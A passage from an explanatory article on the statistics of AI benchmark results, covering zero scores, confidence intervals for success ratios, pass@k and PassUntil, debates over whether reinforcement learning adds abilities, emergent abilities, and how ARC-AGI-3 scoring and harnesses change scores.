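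The formula that assumes rare successes doesn't suit Model C, which succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts. A cruder method is to divide the lowest plausible rate for C by the highest plausible rate for A. The Clopper-Pearson limits are about 50% and 3.6%, so C's success rate is at least about 14 times A's. Dividing the observed scores ranked B and C as equally superior to A, but their lower bounds are very different. Neither ratio has an upper limit, because A's true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

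The choice of method matters most when there are few successes. Möller and Ahrenfeldt put the group with no cases in the numerator, which gives a ratio of zero with an upper limit. The lower bounds below are the reciprocals of their published upper limits.

| Method | 2 against 0, with 20 in each group | 10 against 0, with 100 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to each count | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Exact interval for the odds ratio | 0.19 | 2.4 |
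| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | 0.48 | 3.8 |
| Bayesian regression | 68 | about 210 |

The last method stands out, with a ratio of at least 68 from two cases against none. It places a very wide, seemingly neutral prior on the logarithm of the ratio. Nearly all of that prior's weight falls on enormous or tiny ratios, and observing no cases in one group then rules out one of the two extremes. Möller and Ahrenfeldt advise caution with this method and prefer priors on the two rates themselves. They also tell researchers to report an interval even when one group has no cases, because saying that nothing can be concluded often understates the evidence.

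### Adding a half to each count

A quicker remedy is to add a small number to every count, both successes and failures, so that no count is zero. In 1966 the statistician John Gart suggested adding a half. Model A then has 0.5 successes in 101 attempts and model B has 5.5, so B's success rate is 11 times A's.

If both models made the same number of attempts and a is the number added, the ratio is

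(k + a)/a = 1 + k/a

| Number added | B's ratio to A | C's ratio to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 601 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 6,001 |

Because a is the whole denominator, the analyst can get almost any ratio by changing it. There is some reason to prefer a half or one, since adding a half gives the ratio of the two models' Jeffreys estimates and adding one gives the ratio of their Laplace estimates. But the two resulting ratios still differ by a factor of nearly two, and reporting only "11 times better" omits that B's results are compatible with a tie.

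Möller and Ahrenfeldt also point out that the added counts are imaginary observations. Adding 1 to each of the four counts makes the study look four observations larger than it is, so in a small study the interval is too narrow.

### Repeated attempts at the same problems

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 50 problems and fails all 250. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% for the model's average success rate on those 50 problems. That limit doesn't apply to any single problem, because five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

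It is also too low a limit for the wider pool of similar problems. A model that fails a problem once is more likely than usual to fail it again, because the problem may be one that it finds hard. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never solves a given problem, the four extra attempts add no information. The 250 failures then count as 50, and the limit is about 6%. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for cases in between. With m attempts per problem and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth about

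n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 250 attempts are worth about 83, and the limit is 3.6%.

The lower bound on the ratio weakens in the same way. If the stronger model's eleven successes all came from repeated attempts at two problems, the evidence about the wider pool of problems is closer to two successes against none, and the bound falls from 2.5 to 0.19.

Miller recommended clustered standard errors for related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. These errors depend on how far results in the same group deviate together from the average. When every result is zero, none deviates, so the clustered standard error is also zero.

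Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian alternative that gives each group of questions its own success rate and estimates how much the groups differ. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only this one produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as intended at every sample size. When a model scores zero overall, however, there are no observed differences between groups, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

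### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. The aim, one of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, was to find out whether novices could use AI to perform laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform". OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

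*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

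Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The success ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

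The trial ruled out the expected gain in percentage points but not the expected ratio. The planned rates differ by 21.6 percentage points, which is far outside the trial's interval for the difference, from −9.9 to 6.9 points. Their ratio is 2.1, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

If the five people who succeeded in the internet group had narrowly failed, the AI group would have had four successes and the internet group none. Although dividing four by zero would suggest that AI made novices infinitely more successful, the result would also be compatible with a true success rate in the AI group 0.66 times that of the internet group, which would mean AI made success less likely.

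Hong and colleagues got more information from results other than the main one. After seeing the data, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Because the final step was so hard for both groups, a difference between them was more likely to show up in these earlier steps.

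The low success rate with AI may also reflect the models of the time. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that wrong advice may partly explain the low rate. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit.

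## Whether the weaker model would succeed with more attempts

A model that has failed every attempt may still have a small success rate, and if so it would eventually succeed with more attempts. Whether it is fair to say that the weaker model can't do the task depends on how many attempts it would need.

### Rare, unreachable and impossible successes

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, follows from the success rate p if the attempts are independent:

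pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A solves a problem 0.1% of the time. The chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so A has about a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. This is the rule of three in reverse: if the success rate is p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
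|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 26% |
| One in a billion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weaker model that scores zero may still have a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is 0.1%, a few thousand attempts will probably produce a success. A chance of one in a billion would require about three billion attempts, more than anyone would realistically make on one problem. Success may also be impossible, for example if the shortest correct answer is longer than the harness allows.

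Language models seldom have a success rate of exactly zero. They write by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) at random, and nearly every token in their vocabulary has some chance of being chosen. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce correct reasoning after an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each such attempt would have a one in 10^500 chance of producing a particular 100-token solution. However, many testers exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which can turn a tiny success rate into an exact zero.

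Taken literally, premise 2 is therefore often false, but no experiment could distinguish a success rate of one in 10^500 from zero. A claim that a model "cannot" solve a problem is testable only if it includes a limit, such as 1,000 attempts.

The number of attempts also changes the comparison between models. If model B solves the same problem 10% of the time, it is 100 times as likely as A to succeed in a single attempt. With 64 attempts each, B is 16 times as likely as A to solve the problem at least once. With 1,024 attempts the ratio is 1.6, and with 3,000 it is 1.05.

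A model's single-attempt score on a whole test does not determine its pass@k. A model that scores 1% might have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case its pass@256 is 92%. Or it might always solve one problem in 100 and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@256 is still 1%.

### Measuring very small success rates with PassUntil

Testers usually fix the number of attempts in advance, which may be more than an easy problem needs and too few for a hard one. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called PassUntil, which instead repeats each problem until the model has solved it a set number of times.

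1. The model makes an attempt, and a program checks it immediately.
2. The model keeps trying until r attempts have succeeded, where r can be as low as 1 or 2.
3. The tester divides r by K, the total number of attempts, to estimate the success rate.
4. If the model reaches a maximum number of attempts without success, usually 100,000, the tester records zero.

The estimate r/K is the success rate that makes the observed result most likely, but it can be inaccurate for a single problem. If r is 1 and the true rate is 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7%, because a lucky success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%. Averaging over many problems doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward for every problem. Choosing a larger r reduces the bias.

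Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. On one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the three smallest models had no successes, and the next three had success rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. With one attempt each, all six would probably have failed, which would have hidden the steady improvement.

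To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues treated an answer as a chain of tokens that the model must get right. The chance of producing the whole answer is the product of the chances for each token, which improve predictably as models grow. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to the results, the success rate is about

exp(−c N^(−α))

They fitted this curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, the best prediction was 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Researchers had often cited Emoji Movie, a task of naming films from emojis, as an example of a sudden gain. The same method predicted a rate of 0.31% on that task, and the actual rate was 0.26%.

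On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the curve predicted, so predictions based on small models underestimated larger ones. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 attempts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of such sudden gains, concludes that finer measures smooth out some jumps but not all. For example, models that differ only in the random starting point of their training can fall into two distinct groups, one with the ability and one without.

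PassUntil fails on tasks that a model can pass by guessing. Guessing on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time, and it would take nearly two billion attempts to reduce the sampling error in that rate to one in 100,000, the size of the rates that PassUntil found in small models. Open-ended tasks can have this problem too. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which models of every size produced about equally often.

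### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful outputs more likely. Afterwards the model often solves problems it failed before. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives the model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They test this by giving the base model, which is the model before this training, many more attempts.

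Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both versions received the same prompts and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. From c successes in n attempts, the researchers estimated pass@k for smaller values of k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n would all be failures.

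The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
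| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 training steps, the trained model scored 2.8 times as high as the base model with one attempt but slightly lower with 256. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The trained model scored zero on the other four, so dividing the base model's score by the trained model's would make the base model infinitely better on those problems.

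Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. But when they tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, the distilled model stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

One reason is that this kind of training learns little from problems that the model always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common algorithm compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce. In groups of eight, all the attempts fail 66% of the time on a problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts, and 99% of the time on one that it solves in 0.1%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*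 (Zhou, 2026) argues that rare correct solutions can disappear during training before the model has produced them often enough to reinforce them.

Other researchers replied that Yue and colleagues had tested models with too little training or on the wrong problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer on a wider range of tasks and concluded that this does expand what a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

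*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems on which the base model's pass@k was zero even with many attempts. The model earned almost no reward for a long period, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This change is hard to describe as only a gain in reliability, though it may have begun with a few rare successes.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked 976 mathematics problems. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. Many of these gains could be luck, since one success against none is weak evidence of a higher success rate. Five against none would bring the probability of a chance result below 5%, but only 3 of the 70 problems had that many.

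By the end of training, the model could solve 38 problems that the base model could not, but it could no longer solve 152 that the base model could. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is good evidence that the model lost abilities but no evidence that it gained any. Chen and colleagues found gains when they concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. Pass@256 rose from 53% to 63% on AIME 2025, or from 16 of the 30 problems to 19. It barely changed on two other difficult benchmarks.

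The results may differ for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that need two searches, such as the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating one search many times cannot replace the second. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, and the base model solved one that the trained agent did not. In mathematics without tools, which was not part of the training, each solved three questions that the other did not.

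The evidence for Zhai and colleagues' interpretation of the five gains as new abilities is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be an 11% chance that at least five of the six changes were gains. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would have a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

Other recent studies mostly found that training made existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training. The base model failed them when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens randomly, it solved each problem within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Dividing the trained model's score by the base model's original score of zero would make the trained model infinitely better on these problems,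 but even a perfect model would succeed only about four times as often as the base model did with random sampling.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had already learned two strategies became better at choosing between them. Models that had learned only one strategy improved for a while and then stopped. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found evidence for both sides in a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while its pass@1 kept rising.

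New abilities are easier to demonstrate when the training includes outside help. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, then trained it on a small number of worked solutions from a teacher before using reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

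Reinforcement learning seems mostly to turn rare successes into common ones, while adding some new abilities. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the balance could be different for the leading models.

### Correct answers by guessing

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of answering a given problem correctly within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Real models do not guess uniformly, but if a base model catches up after a thousand attempts, some of its successes may be due to luck.

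Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used another model to check the reasoning several times. When only the answer counted, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on easier benchmarks, where the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. The checking model can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgments by hand.

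Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare successes themselves. The base model had solved 25 elementary problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. They also removed AIME problems with easily guessed answers. Among the hardest remaining problems that the base model answered, five of the six clear cases had a valid solution. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore inflates pass@k on the AIME but does not fully explain why base models catch up.

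### Estimating a success rate from milestones

Long tasks are expensive to repeat thousands of times. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed dividing a task into milestones. Testers start the model at each milestone in turn, as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

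p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose a task has five stages, and the model completes each one 10% of the time. It would then complete the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. With milestones, 50 attempts at each stage would produce about five successes per stage. Those 250 short attempts would be enough for a rough estimate of the overall success rate, though chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or three.

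Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method in which a human expert repeatedly picks the best of several actions suggested by the model. They reduce the final estimate to allow for the expert's help.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* by comparing the estimates with directly measured success rates. The milestone method underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it on every task.

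Multiplying the rates can badly underestimate a model's chance of success when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Suppose a model correctly understands a computer system in one run out of ten and then completes all five stages, but otherwise fails at the first. Its true success rate is 10%. If it has to work out the system again at every milestone, it completes each stage 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of one in 100,000. The method also doesn't count successes that bypass the milestones.

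Milestones can show progress even when no attempt fully succeeds, as the count of capabilities on ExploitBench did for Claude Sonnet 5. But we can't infer from that count alone how often the model would complete an exploit.

### Recognizing a correct attempt

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which attempt was correct. Yue and colleagues use it to study the limits of what models can solve. They distinguish it from practical methods of choosing an answer, which may miss a correct attempt.

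If A has a success rate of 0.1%, then 3,000 attempts will contain about three correct answers. A reliable automatic check, such as a complete set of tests for a program, can find them. With such a check, A's rare successes are useful to anyone willing to pay for all the attempts, and the cost per success is a fair basis for comparing A with a stronger model.

An imperfect check is much less useful. If it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about 33 of the 3,000 answers will pass, and only three of those are correct. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the wrong answers are so varied that three matching ones stand out. Without any way to check, an answer picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt by A.

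## Zeros that come from the scoring, the set-up or the choice of problems

A model can do most of a task correctly and still score zero. The scoring may give no credit for unfinished work, the software around the model may limit what it can do, or the designers may have kept only problems that similar models fail. In each case, a different test could give the same model a score well above zero.

### Tasks in which every step must be right

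Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its success rate is p^20. A model that gets half of its steps right completes the task about once in a million attempts. A model that gets 90% of its steps right completes it 12% of the time. The stronger model gets only 1.8 times as many steps right, but it completes the task about 127,000 (1.8^20) times as often.

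| Steps in the task | Success rate at 50% per step | Success rate at 90% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 357 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 127,000 |
| 50 | under a trillionth of 1% | 0.5% | 6 trillion |

On a test of 100 such tasks with 20 steps each, the weaker model would almost certainly score zero. The models are the same in every row, so the ratio depends on the task length the designers chose.

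The steps of a real task are not independent, and a model can often correct its mistakes. If both models corrected half of their errors, they would get 75% and 95% of steps right. Their success rates on the 20-step task would then be 0.3% and 36%, and the ratio would fall from 127,000 to 113.

### Sudden gains as an effect of scoring

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which small language models appear to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If p is now the chance of getting each token right, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

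For a five-digit answer, with one token per digit, the two scores look like this:

| Digits right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |

On a 50-question test, the first two models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear between the second model and the fourth.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They then kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, and every model scored above chance. The small models' apparent zeros had therefore come partly from too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent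 abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

Other researchers found jumps that finer scoring did not remove. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) tried partial-credit scores on three tasks, and the jumps remained on all three. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on two multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the model's prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous measure, scoring each answer by its worst-predicted token, but models trained from different random starting points still fell into separate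 clusters.

Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. One measure Schaeffer and colleagues used flags a jump only if the range of scores is more than 100 times the typical step between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step sudden. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) agrees with Berti and colleagues that the choice of score explains only some of the jumps.

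A more practical reply is that users often need the whole task done. If the correct sum is 1,134 and a model answers 9,134, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 8,000. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* left word unscrambling out of its comparison of scores because only an exact match makes sense for that task. For someone who needs all 20 steps completed, one success in a million attempts is useless, and the ratio of 127,000 correctly describes how much more often the stronger model completes them all.

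However, that ratio doesn't measure how much the model itself has changed, and the weaker model's zero doesn't show how close it is to being useful. A model that improved from 50% to 80% accuracy per step would still complete the task only 1.2% of the time, so it would probably score zero on a test of 20 such tasks. Yet another ten points per step would raise its completion rate to 12%. Counting correct steps would have shown the improvement from 50% to 80%.

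### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into scores

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, gives credit for each level a player completes, but the credit falls quickly if the player is slow. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without the square, a player who took twice as many actions as the human would still get 50%, which the designers thought too generous.

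Because the scoring squares efficiency, score ratios exaggerate differences in efficiency. On a level that takes the human 10 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 6.25% and a model that takes 20 scores 25%. The second model is twice as efficient but gets four times the score.

Each level of a game is also weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

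On the official leaderboard, testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model that needs 100 actions where a human needs 10 would be stopped after 50 and score zero instead of 1%. Under this limit, the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calls the effect on scores negligible. That is reasonable for score differences, since the limit lowers a model's score on any level by less than four points, but it can change a finite score ratio into an undefined one.

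### Ratios between the launch scores

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the scores of four leading models when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The April 2026 version of the foundation's paper lists different scores for the same models.

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
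| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

No score changed by more than a quarter of a percentage point between the March and April figures, but the ratios between scores changed a lot. Gemini went from infinitely better than Grok to four times better, and Opus 4.6 went from slightly worse than GPT-5.4 to two and a half times better.

The foundation changed its scoring between the two sets of figures. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline changed from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. The foundation expected these changes to raise scores slightly, but GPT-5.4's score fell, so the new rules cannot be the only reason for the differences.

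Scores this low may depend on a few easy levels. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play will sometimes win it. In a game with seven levels, a model that completes only the tutorial, at human efficiency, scores 1/28, or 3.6%. The leaderboard uses 55 private games, so about six such wins would give Gemini's March score of 0.37%, and about four would give Opus 4.6's 0.25%. Winning two more tutorial levels could therefore account for the ratio of 1.5 between the two models.

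Even Grok's 0.00% doesn't prove that it never completed a level. A model that completed only the tutorial of one six-level game, using five times as many actions as a human, would score 0.19% on that game and about 0.003% across all 55 games, which rounds to 0.00%.

A higher score does not always come from better understanding, either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two public games in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed only the first level. In one, it correctly worked out that the objects moved as mirror images and scored 0.15%. In the other, it misunderstood what a click did but still passed the level quickly and scored 2.04%, nearly 14 times as much. The misunderstanding then stopped it on the second level.

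Comparing the models with people is harder still, because the published figures measure different things. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI, a ratio of 385. The human figure means only that people can solve every game, while the AI figure is a score for efficiency. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### The same model in different software

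The foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple. While developing the benchmark, the foundation hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses around a few public games, and then tested them on other games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the foundation's simple harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which lets the model write code to search the record of its own actions. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with both harnesses.

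Opus 4.6 scored zero on the game TR87 without the Duke harness but played it almost perfectly with the harness, so its zero came from the set-up. Dividing the two scores would make the model infinitely better than itself. BP35 is harder to interpret, because the Duke harness didn't help there but another harness might have. BP35 is also hard for people. Only 2 of 14 players completed the public version, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

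The foundation concluded that the model could read the games and send its moves without difficulty but lacked a strategy, which the harness partly supplied. It therefore keeps harnesses built for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. This is a fair choice for a test of how models handle unfamiliar problems on their own, but it means that an official zero does not show that the model would fail with specialized tools.

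OpenAI raised a different complaint about the standard harness in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest parts of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters.

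OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings.

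OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet said that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, unlike harnesses made for the benchmark. The headline's comparison is weaker, because it sets GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, beside an official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

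The foundation then tested OpenAI's next major model with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it would be fairer to compare scores at the same setting.

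| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected the score with OpenAI's memory features, but changed it more than threefold with the standard harness. The foundation also observed that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. A set-up that helps a model work out the game can therefore raise its score on that game from zero to nearly the maximum, as happened on TR87.

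A ratio between two models' scores is especially misleading if they took the test in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 146 times as high with the same harness and 232 times as high with OpenAI's memory features. The second ratio is partly due to the memory features, and nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored with them.

Testing every model with the same harness doesn't fully solve the problem, because a feature that one model relies on may be useless to another. The foundation now publishes scores from a standard harness, which compare models under the same minimal conditions, and scores that show what each model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

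### Problems chosen because models fail them

Designers of hard benchmarks often test candidate problems on current models and discard those the models solve. Phan, Gatti and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam this way, using leading models as the filter. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but also guarantees that the models used in the filtering will score low.

Suppose an old model and a rival each solve 800 of 1,000 problems, including 700 that both solve, so they are equally good on the full set. A designer then keeps only the 200 problems that the old model failed. On this new test, the old model scores 0%, while the rival solves 100 problems and scores 50%. That makes the rival "infinitely better" than a model it tied with on the full set. Filtering against the rival instead would have reversed the result.

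The same thing happens when the second model is newer. It may well be better, but the filtered test exaggerates its lead because the filter removes only the problems the old model solved. Comparing both models on the original pool would avoid this.

Chance adds to the effect when a model can solve a problem on some attempts and not on others. Suppose its success rates on the candidate problems are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the designer keeps every problem the model fails on a single attempt. Its average success rate on those problems is still one in three. If the designer keeps only problems the model fails on all five attempts, the average is one in seven. The failures used to select the problems shouldn't count as the model's score, and a fresh run would usually give a result above zero.

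Designers can also choose problems without looking at which ones current models fail. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested each game on about ten people and considered only games that at least two of them completed. It also rejected levels that random moves would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Neither rule guarantees a low score for language models, and the human tests ensure that no model scored zero because a game had no solution.

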